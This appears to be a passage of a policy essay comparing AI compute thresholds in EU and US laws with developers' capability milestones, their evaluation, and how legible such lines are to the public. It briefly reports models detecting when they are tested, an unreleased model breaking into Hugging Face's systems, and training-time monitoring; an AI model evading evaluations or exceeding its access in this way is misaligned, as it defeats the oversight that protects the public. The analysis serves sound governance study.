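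The EU uses a compute cutoff as evidence that a model has reached a milestone. The AI Act covers models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. This presumption resembles the British clause that treats the primitive streak as having appeared by day 14, except that an AI developer may try to rebut it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Basic duties on documentation and copyright begin at a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank.

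California's duties can begin before a model exists. The law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A start-up with $40 million in revenue would therefore become a frontier developer when it began a training run that will use 2 × 10^26 operations. When it released the model, it would have to publish a short report including the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them.

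If the start-up's revenue later rises to $600 million, it will also have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. California thus uses a fixed number to decide which companies must set capability milestones, but lets them choose what those milestones are.

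New York moved its law closer to California's in 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, accredited universities doing academic research are exempt regardless of what they train. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a requirement that large developers hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company and publish the auditor's report, with redactions where necessary.

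The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, copied much of this. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definitions largely matched those in the state laws. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, one difference was that even the draft's lighter tier applied only to companies with more than $50 million in revenue.

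In July, six members of the House introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a narrower bill that grew out of the draft. It keeps the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, although the introduced text misprints the number as "10✖26", which would be 260. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the intended figure. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties of this kind. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

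### How lawmakers chose the numbers

No experiment has found that models become dangerous at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* criticizes the definitions as having "no strong technical basis". The criticism is fair with respect to danger, but each number made sense relative to the largest models of the time.

Heim and Koessler describe three places to set a threshold. A threshold above the most advanced existing models applies only to the next generation, whose abilities are hardest to predict. One set at the level of those models lets the government check companies' assurances about products already on sale. A lower one gives a margin of safety but burdens many developers whose models later turn out to be harmless.

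To avoid imposing undue burdens, the executive order set its general threshold of 10^26 above every known model. By July 2024, nine months after Biden signed the order, nobody had officially reported a model over that threshold. The EU set its threshold of 10^25 at the level of the leading models. By the same month, one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially passed it. Outside estimates also put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 above 10^25, and Heim and Koessler thought there might be a handful more. Clark predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected, because many could afford a $10 million training run and very few had spent $100 million.

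CSIS found that most state bills still used the American order's threshold as their reference point, and that EU negotiators had also used it as a benchmark. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* likewise traces the Illinois figure to the order.

The 10^26 threshold covered no models in 2023, but it already applied to models in use when California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, so copying the number did not preserve its purpose. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the first model to pass 10^26 was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. CSIS reports that by May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, was tracking three models above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. These are probably undercounts, because leading developers often keep the figures needed for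 an estimate secret.

Political bargaining had more influence on the dollar thresholds. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. SB 53 initially used a threshold of $100 million in revenue instead. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the increase to $500 million among several changes made to address opponents' concerns.

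Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a weak guide to how dangerous its models are. In California, a laboratory that raised billions from investors and trained a very capable model but sold nothing would owe only the lighter duties. The FRONTIER Act tries to fix this by setting a minimum for spending on AI over the previous three years, at $1 billion for large developers and $10 billion for very large ones. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that this would leave smaller innovators free to build. But a large developer must also have had more than $50 million in revenue over the same period, so the laboratory with no sales would still escape the heavier duties.

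The order's threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than its general one. Specialised tools, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins, need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models. At Clark's prices, 10^23 operations cost only about $100,000, which many university laboratories could afford. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold made sense for such tools, because researchers had little evidence of scaling laws for them and because data quality mattered much more. By July 2024 only one model was thought to have passed the biological threshold. The state laws have no biological threshold and cover only models "designed for generality of output", so a tool built solely to design proteins falls outside them however much compute it uses.

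### What goes into the total

Developers usually train a model in stages. They first pre-train it on a very large body of data, then fine-tune it on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. Under California's SB 53, as quoted by the California Department of Technology, total compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. Illinois has the same rule. The EU also counts compute used for everything intended to improve the model before release, including generating synthetic data, which is training material written by another AI model.

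Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training compute, and that developers fine-tune a model so many times that constant recounting would be a burden. They found that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. Apart from one small robotics model, the most it added was about 14%.

That last argument has weakened because the figures come from 2024, and developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, especially for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A model that uses 7 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning exceeds the California threshold, but it would not if only pre-training counted.

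Even a complete count of training compute can badly understate the effect of later training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can have the same effect as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. A model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and another 1% of fine-tuning would stay just under 10^26, but it might perform like a model trained with nearly 5 × 10^26. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators allow for this when they choose the threshold, by judging finished products such as ChatGPT and perhaps leaving a tenfold margin for future improvements.

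Compute cutoffs are also hard to apply when one company modifies another's model. If every business that fine-tuned a large model had to count the compute used to train it, thousands of small firms would become frontier developers. California avoids this by counting only the compute the developer itself has used or intends to use. A firm that uses 10^24 operations to adapt a model trained with 3 × 10^26 is working with a frontier model, but on the most natural reading of the law it is not a frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York likewise excludes companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models.

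Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one, with a provider's legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, or about $13 million at Clark's prices. A firm that spent $100,000 on fine-tuning would be far below that cutoff. If the original model is one with systemic risk and the firm cannot find out or estimate its training compute, the cutoff is a third of 10^25 operations.

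### What stays outside the total

Companies run many experiments before the final training run, and the state laws do not expressly count them. A proposed Michigan law would come closer to doing so. Under the test CSIS describes, a developer must have spent over $5 million on computing for one model and over $100 million on all its models in the previous year. The test seems aimed at companies like the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose R1 model reportedly cost only $6 million to train but followed hundreds of experiments.

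Another gap is the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU counts but California's rule does not mention. This matters for distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one and so gain some of the larger model's ability with less compute. An earlier version of New York's law expressly covered distilled models, but legislators removed that provision.

The American laws count "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU counts only floating-point ones. Nearly all AI training now uses floating-point arithmetic, but Heim and Koessler recommended that the EU simply refer to "operations", in case that changes.

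The largest omission from the legal thresholds is the compute that a model uses after release. Generating one token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training on one token takes. Generating about 47 trillion tokens with Llama 3.1 405B would take as much compute as Meta used to train it.

The Center for Data Innovation considers training compute a poor measure, especially for reasoning models, because they use so much of their compute to answer each question. A model that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000 uses about 50 times as much compute on that question and may solve a much harder problem, but its training compute stays the same. If a threshold also counted the compute used to answer questions, it would lose one of its main advantages, which is that developers can calculate a model's total before release. They cannot know in advance how many questions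 people will ask or how long the answers will be.

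## Capability milestones in AI safety frameworks

The companies that train the largest models also set their own thresholds, which depend on what a model can do rather than how much compute was used to train it. By December 2025, twelve developers had published safety frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the frameworks contained capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development. xAI and a smaller developer called Magic relied heavily on benchmark scores, but most of the others described their milestones in words. Microsoft said it did so because qualitative thresholds are more flexible while AI risk assessment is still young.

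### Three dangers, several wordings

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all have a milestone for help with biological weapons. Anthropic still listed the July 2026 version of its policy as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's was current at the end of 2025.

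| Developer | Who gets the help | What the model helps them do | Compared with | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated | Protections at least as strong as its "ASL-3" set |
| OpenAI ("High" level) | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 | Security controls during development, and safeguards before release |
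| Google DeepMind | Groups with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI | Measures to reduce the risk |

A new model's measured effect depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose novices could complete 10% of a task with the tools of 2021, 40% with last year's chatbots and 44% with a new model. The new model's gain is four percentage points over last year's chatbots, but 34 over the tools of 2021. Under OpenAI's wording, the relevant gain is 34 points, so a company cannot excuse a dangerous model by pointing out that its competitors' models are nearly as dangerous.

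OpenAI has two levels for cyberattacks, High and the more serious Critical. OpenAI explained in August 2026 that a model can reach the Critical level in two ways. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, but one at the Critical level needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Anthropic's current list of thresholds contains no milestone for cyberattacks.

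Anthropic's milestone for automated AI research is the most elaborate of these. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company also treats the milestone as met if it sees or expects to see AI capabilities improving at twice the normal rate, if automated research is a plausible cause of much of the increase, and if the trend looks likely to accelerate further.

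"Double the rate" means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much compute and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9-fold. Doubling the rate would therefore require an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year. If AI doubled the pace of progress on algorithms and compute grew as usual, the gain would be 27-fold (9 × 3). That is a year and a half of normal progress, so the milestone would not be met.

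### What Anthropic has to do at the research milestone

Once it reaches this milestone, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans to test its models systematically for harmful tendencies, pursue ambitious security research, and publish risk reports that at least one disinterested outside expert has reviewed.

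The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from 2023, committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current version requires a delay only in narrower circumstances. One is when Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Another is when all its close competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs.

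Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. This is a serious argument, but it means the promise to wait does not apply in a close race against careless competitors, when many people would most want it to.

### How a company decides that a model has crossed

A determination starts with a threat model, a plausible account of how an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe. One of Meta's threat models describes small groups with little skill becoming able to carry out complex laboratory procedures reliably. The company then works out what an AI model would have to do for the scenario to happen. Google DeepMind defines its milestones as the minimum set of capabilities needed. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models.

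Evaluators usually begin with cheap automated question sets. For instance, Anthropic used LAB-Bench, a public benchmark for biology research, when it assessed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. A model that fails basic questions is unlikely to guide a novice through laboratory work, so a low score can be enough to rule out that capability. A high score is less conclusive, because answering questions about a procedure is much easier than carrying it out.

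Even a low score means little if the evaluators did not bring out the model's full ability. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. If a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. An attacker who can recognise a correct answer could make all ten attempts and use one that succeeded. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, which makes a low score harder to trust.

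If a model does well on the quick tests, evaluators turn to slower ones that involve people. Specialists may question the model at length and judge how useful its advice would be. In an uplift trial, one group of volunteers attempts a task with the model's help and another attempts it without. The difference between their results is the uplift.

Evaluators then have to decide how far below the milestone a model must be to count as safe. They need a margin because users will find better ways to use the model after release. Anthropic's original policy set a sixfold margin to allow for further scaling, but the company dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of evaluation could not support such a precise number. Instead, it required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the milestone. No margin is completely safe, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges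 as a limitation of its analysis that capabilities may change suddenly with scale.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each risk report and on any release that depends on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

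### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Eight days earlier, a version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had taken effect. That version included a milestone much like the biological one in the table, but it also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that reached the milestone needed the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic had released every earlier Claude model under the weaker ASL-2.

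The most informative evidence came from an uplift trial in which volunteers had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders scored the plans. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, volunteers with only basic internet resources averaged 25%. Those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Volunteers with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, averaged 42%, or 1.7 times the score of the internet-only group.

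Anthropic had earlier estimated that the risk would remain acceptable with an uplift of up to 2.8 times. The control group scored 25%, so that limit corresponds to a score of 70%. The system card reported a score of 63% plus or minus 13 points for Claude Opus 4, which was too close to be reassuring because the margin of error includes 70%. The trial was also only a proxy for the danger in the milestone, since it measured how well people could plan, not whether they had the practical skill to carry out the plan.

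Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model had reached the milestone. It could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, so it applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution, without concluding that the model had reached the milestone. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2. As under Britain's 14-day rule, the duty began without proof that the milestone had been reached, but here the trigger was the evaluators' own doubt, which outsiders could not verify by checking a date.

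The protections include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen conversations and block dangerous ones, and stronger security against theft of the model. If the protections were unnecessary, the main downsides were some blocked questions from legitimate biologists and extra spending on security. If Anthropic had left out protections that were needed, novices would have received useful help with a weapon. It made sense to add the protections while the risk was still uncertain, because adding them unnecessarily would do less harm than wrongly leaving them out.

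### What later models led to

Anthropic's current policy commits it to keep protections at least as strong as those of ASL-3. The harder decisions since then have concerned AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the research milestone then in force, but said that ruling the milestone out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 anyway, because it had promised at the launch of Claude Opus 4.5 to write one for every clearly more capable model.

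On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the current research milestone. It based this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", according to the filing as quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). A day earlier, Anthropic had reported in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the milestone, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

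The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. But some of the policy's other duties, such as a full outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, apply when a particular model crosses the milestone. If the company has reached the milestone but none of its released models has, it is unclear when those duties begin.

Three weeks later Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. The policy lets the company pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

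OpenAI's first Critical determination also began with uncertainty, when the company announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks in an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI's previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the High level. After further tests, OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra met the milestone (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI had slowed the model's release and warned users that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

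The company also added monitoring during training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, describes classifiers that check every token a model processes, are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and add about 20% to the compute needed. OpenAI also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because most of it dated from 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building.

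### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly left the choice of milestones to the companies, as California did with the frameworks that SB 53 requires. One company could set its biological milestone at a model that can help a novice, another at a model that can replace a world-class expert, and both could comply. However, a company that ignored its own published framework would break the law, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

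The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is somewhat more demanding. Developers can voluntarily sign it to show how they comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 4.1, signatories must define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk they identify, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They must define the tiers in terms of capabilities, though they may add other measures, such as a model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk.

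The requirement for an unreached tier means that a developer must describe the next level of danger in advance, as well as the dangers its models already pose. If a model reaches the highest tier, the developer must write a new tier. But the Code, like California's law, leaves the content of the tiers to each developer.

Companies have fitted these duties around their existing frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document showing how its practices matched California's law and the EU Code, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. According to GovAI, company frameworks also served as a basis for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

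### The case for milestones

Supporters argue that milestones depend directly on the danger a model poses. A small model that learned from a larger one might help a novice build a biological weapon after only 10^24 operations of training. It would reach a biological milestone despite being far below the compute thresholds in American law. A weather-forecasting model trained with 10^27 operations would exceed those thresholds without reaching the milestone.

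Milestones also show what kind of protection a model needs. A law that applies above 10^26 operations does not distinguish between models with dangerous abilities in biology and those with dangerous abilities in hacking. When Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the biological milestone, it knew which conversations the classifiers had to block. OpenAI's decision on Astra led instead to limits on the use of the model's hacking abilities and closer monitoring of what it did.

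The weakness of capability milestones is that they trigger protections only after somebody has recognised the capability. During testing in the summer of 2026, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new monitoring was not running on that model. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A compute threshold could have required monitoring from the first day of training without anyone having to judge the model's abilities correctly.

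### Companies that mark their own work

The main objection is that the same company writes the milestone, runs the tests and judges the results, and stands to lose money if its model crosses the milestone. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about what the policy means, and full outside review is required only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the research milestone. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can, however, ask for a review at any time.

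A company can also change the protections that a milestone triggers. Eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic amended its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. It had a reasonable argument that the biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from the few employees able to steal the model. But it did not need anyone outside the company to approve the change.

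Companies sometimes make decisions under their own frameworks that go against their interests. Anthropic accepted extra burdens for Claude Opus 4 merely because it was unsure whether the model had reached a milestone, and OpenAI slowed the release of its most capable model. But these are only the publicly known cases. If a company wrongly decided that a model was below a milestone, outsiders would probably not find out until something went wrong.

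Outside evaluators could do part of this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, which differ in how much auditors must take on trust. The lowest is the best current practice. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Auditors would have access to confidential information and choose their own tests, instead of only confirming results the company had selected.

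Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, which he runs, has started working with outside evaluators who are embedded in the company and have access similar to that of employees. Under its policy, Anthropic requires reviewers of its risk reports to have no financial interest in the company and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

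Auditors can repeat a test and question how the company interpreted it. If they check a company only against its own framework, however, they will not catch a badly chosen milestone. The bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would go further by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations and block dangerous models. One bill, a revised FRONTIER Act, would no longer override stronger state laws. Another, the MONITOR Act, would require a company to get government approval before releasing an advanced model.

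## Whether the public can read the line

An audit may satisfy a regulator, but few members of the public will ever read one. The public still matters to a threshold, because voters support or oppose it and legislators have to defend it when somebody wants it moved. A threshold is legible to the extent that people can tell where the line is, why it is there, and whether anyone has crossed it. The main thresholds for embryos and AI do well on some of these points and badly on others.

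| Threshold | Where is it? | Why there? | Has anyone crossed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days of embryo growth | Clear to anyone who can count | Unclear until somebody explains the primitive streak | Clear to an inspector with the laboratory's records |
| Appearance of the primitive streak | Clear to an embryologist, obscure to most other people | Fairly clear once explained, though many people reject the reason | Clear only to someone who looked at the embryo at the time |
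| 10^26 training operations | Exact, but hard to picture | Unclear, since no known danger begins there | Clear to the developer, while outsiders have to estimate |
| A model that helps a novice make a biological weapon | Clear in extreme cases, vague in between | Obvious | Unclear without specialist tests, which the developer usually runs |

A fourteen-day limit is easy to understand because everybody uses days, whereas nobody uses floating-point operations in daily life. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) compares training compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus, which explains what developers are counting but not how large the number is. If all eight billion people on Earth moved one bead a second, they would need about 400 million years to reach 10^26 movements and about 40 million to reach 10^25. Few readers could say which of those sounds dangerous. Even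 legislators missed a misprint that turned the FRONTIER Act's threshold into 260 operations, and it remained in the text as introduced. Somebody would surely have noticed if an embryo bill had said 140 days.

Outsiders also struggle to say which models have passed a compute threshold. Sexton cites Epoch AI for at least 30 models above the European threshold of 10^25 operations by June 2025. CSIS, also relying on Epoch AI, counted only about 18 in May 2026. The two think tanks probably used different lists, but anyone looking for the number of models above the threshold would find conflicting counts.

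People need no training to understand the bioweapon milestone or see why it matters, but a newspaper reader cannot work out whether a model has reached it. Even after a trial with volunteers, Anthropic's own evaluators could not say whether Claude Opus 4 had reached it.

### What dialogues, polls and experiments have found

Researchers who study public attitudes mostly ask whether people approve of a limit. In 2023 the Human Developmental Biology Initiative, a British research consortium, held workshops on embryo research with 70 members of the public, who were broadly open to extending the fourteen-day limit if regulation stayed strict. The Nuffield Council later held a larger dialogue, whose participants were less supportive of 56 days. Devaney wrote that some people's views on embryo research came from a personal connection, such as being a patient or a donor, and others' from religious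 or general beliefs.

Organisers of such dialogues explain the science and the law before they ask for opinions, so the results show what people think of a limit once they understand it, not how many would have understood it unaided. Participants could easily see that a limit of 56 days was a much larger step than one of 28, because both were counted in days. They would have needed more explanation of the biology to compare the end of neural tube closure with the end of the embryonic period.

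Surveys on AI have the same limitation. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, reports that thousands of citizens and experts prioritised "clear and enforceable red lines" in a consultation for the 2025 AI Action Summit and in a civil society poll. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was shown to be safe and controllable, or should never build it. These results show that people want limits, but they give little evidence of whether people would recognise the limit when a company reached it. Experts disagree about what would count as superhuman.

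The closest experimental evidence comes from a game about climate change. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg put players in groups of ten and let them contribute money to avoid a shared loss, which occurred if the group's total fell short of a threshold. Groups usually contributed enough when players knew the threshold, but cooperation collapsed when they knew only the range it fell in. Uncertainty about the size of the loss reduced cooperation much less.

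This is good evidence that people coordinate better when they all know where a threshold is. It is weaker evidence about law, because the loss in the game was automatic, while a regulator has to notice a breach and be willing to act.

### Does a clear line hold better under pressure?

Defenders of fixed numbers often claim that a clear line is harder to push back than a vague one. The argument has four premises:

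1. People who disagree about a technology would rather settle on some limit than have none.
2. They tend to settle on a limit that stands out from its neighbours.
3. Everyone can tell when somebody has gone past it.
4. Beyond that limit, no other stopping place stands out as much, so one concession makes the next more likely.

If all four are true, people have a reason to defend a line even if they would have drawn it somewhere else.

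Agreement on a limit depends on a shared wish to stop. In the British debate in 1990, both sides could prefer a 14-day limit on embryo research to no law. But someone who thinks an embryo deserves full protection from fertilisation accepts 14 days only as the least bad option, and will support a total ban as soon as one can pass. AI companies may not want to stop either. A company that expects to profit from crossing a limit before its rivals has little interest in agreeing where everyone should stop, however clear the limit is.

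The premise that some limits stand out comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two had not arranged a time or place. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. He also asked people to call heads or tails, with a prize if they matched a partner they could not talk to. Thirty-six chose heads and six chose tails. Heads is no better than tails, but each person expects the other to pick it. Schelling called such choices focal points. His samples were small and informal, though later experimenters found the same pattern.

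Schelling argued that enemies in the Second World War could recognise "no gas" as a limit without negotiating, while "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and in what circumstances.

By this standard 14 days is a good focal point, because two weeks is a familiar period. Zero is a better one, so countries with a total ban, such as Germany, have an easier line to hold. A longer limit has at least two rival focal points, four weeks and 30 days, and official bodies have recommended both. For AI, 10^26 stands out mainly to people who write numbers as powers of ten. But precedent can make a number stand out even when its size means nothing to most people, and American state legislators seem to have settled on 10^26 because the 2023 executive order had already used it.

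A limit is little use as a focal point if people cannot see who has broken it, and breaches of the fourteen-day limit are much easier to see than breaches of the compute thresholds. A laboratory that exceeds fourteen days leaves dated records or has to falsify them. A developer that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations and reported 0.9 × 10^26 might cross the American threshold without anyone outside the company noticing.

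In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the American law professor Eugene Volokh described several ways that a policy someone likes could raise the chance of another that they dislike. In one, people ignore changes too small to be worth a fight, until the changes add up to something they would have resisted. In another, people take existing law as evidence of what is right, so each new law changes their opinions about the next.

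If researchers asked for one more day every year, hardly anyone would campaign over day 15, but after 14 years the limit would be 28 days. A well-known number offers some protection against this, because people would notice that moving from 14 to 15 breaks a long-standing agreement. It offers much less protection against changes in opinion. If Parliament adopts a limit of 30 days, people may come to regard 30 as natural and 31 as a small step. Volokh thought such slippery slopes were a real risk but not a certainty, and that people had to judge them case by case.

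The history of the fourteen-day limit gives this premise modest support. The premise has only really been tested since 2016, but since then researchers seem to have kept to the limit even where no law required it and after the ISSCR stopped insisting on it. Technical difficulty may also have held them back.

### What an arbitrary number can answer

A sceptic can accept all of this and still ask why the limit should be 14 days rather than 15. The reason can't be found in the number itself. If custom is the only reason to stop at 14 days, the limit may fail once enough people question it.

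This objection is partly right. Some arbitrary rules survive questioning well. British drivers, for example, have a good reason to keep left, which is that all the other drivers do. No driver gains by switching sides alone, but a researcher might gain a great deal from the fifteenth day, and a company from the next large training run. Their reason to comply depends on expecting that others will comply and that the limit will last. A public argument about whether the limit deserves to last can weaken both expectations.

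A numerical cutoff is safer when there is an independent reason to draw the line near that number. Warnock could justify the 14-day limit by the primitive streak, which appears at about that point, and although people could reject that reason, they could not say she had none. The 10^26 threshold was once justified because it was above the compute used to train any known model, but developers have since trained models that exceed it. Anyone who defends it today has to rely mostly on the fact that several laws already use it.

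### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Describing the danger in plain words instead of numbers can also make a threshold legible. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two non-profit groups launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Over 90 organisations and more than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award.

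The campaign gives examples of possible red lines but does not endorse any of them. Some would restrict what people do with AI, and others would restrict what AI systems themselves can do. They vary a great deal in legibility:

- **Nuclear weapons.** Governments would not let AI systems decide to launch them. Almost anyone can understand this limit and the reason for it, but military secrecy would make a breach very hard to see.
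- **Self-replication.** Developers would not build systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Copying is fairly easy to identify. "Significantly" would need a definition.
- **Persuasion.** Nobody would use systems that "demonstrably exceed human expert levels" of persuasion to manipulate large populations. This sounds clear until somebody has to choose the experts and the test.
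- **Cyberattacks.** Developers would not release uncontrolled agents that find and exploit software flaws systematically faster than defenders can patch them. The danger is plain, but people could argue for months about when it began.

The OECD post describes a way to sharpen limits like these. Experts first describe what behaviour is definitely acceptable and what is definitely not, then use case studies to shrink the grey area between them. For biological weapons, explaining how vaccines work would be acceptable and guiding a novice through making a dangerous virus would not. Helping a stranger fix a failed laboratory procedure might fall in between, depending on the procedure. The post uses "power-seeking" as its hard case, because an AI system that asks for more computing power may only be trying to finish its user's task.

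A precisely defined limit can be clear to the public even when the developer does not know whether its system will stay within it. The post argues that developers should have to prove in advance that their systems will stay within the limits, and concludes that for many current language models they "probably" cannot. Developers do not understand the models' inner workings well enough, and people keep finding ways around the safeguards.

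Leaving out specific lines probably helped the campaign attract signatures, because agreeing on an area of concern is much easier than agreeing on where in that area a ban should begin. The Call's signatories broadly share a reason but have not chosen a line, whereas members of Parliament in 1990 could vote for the same number for different reasons. The campaign reports that six workshops in five countries kept arriving at the same six areas of concern, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

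### The threshold of 50 casualties

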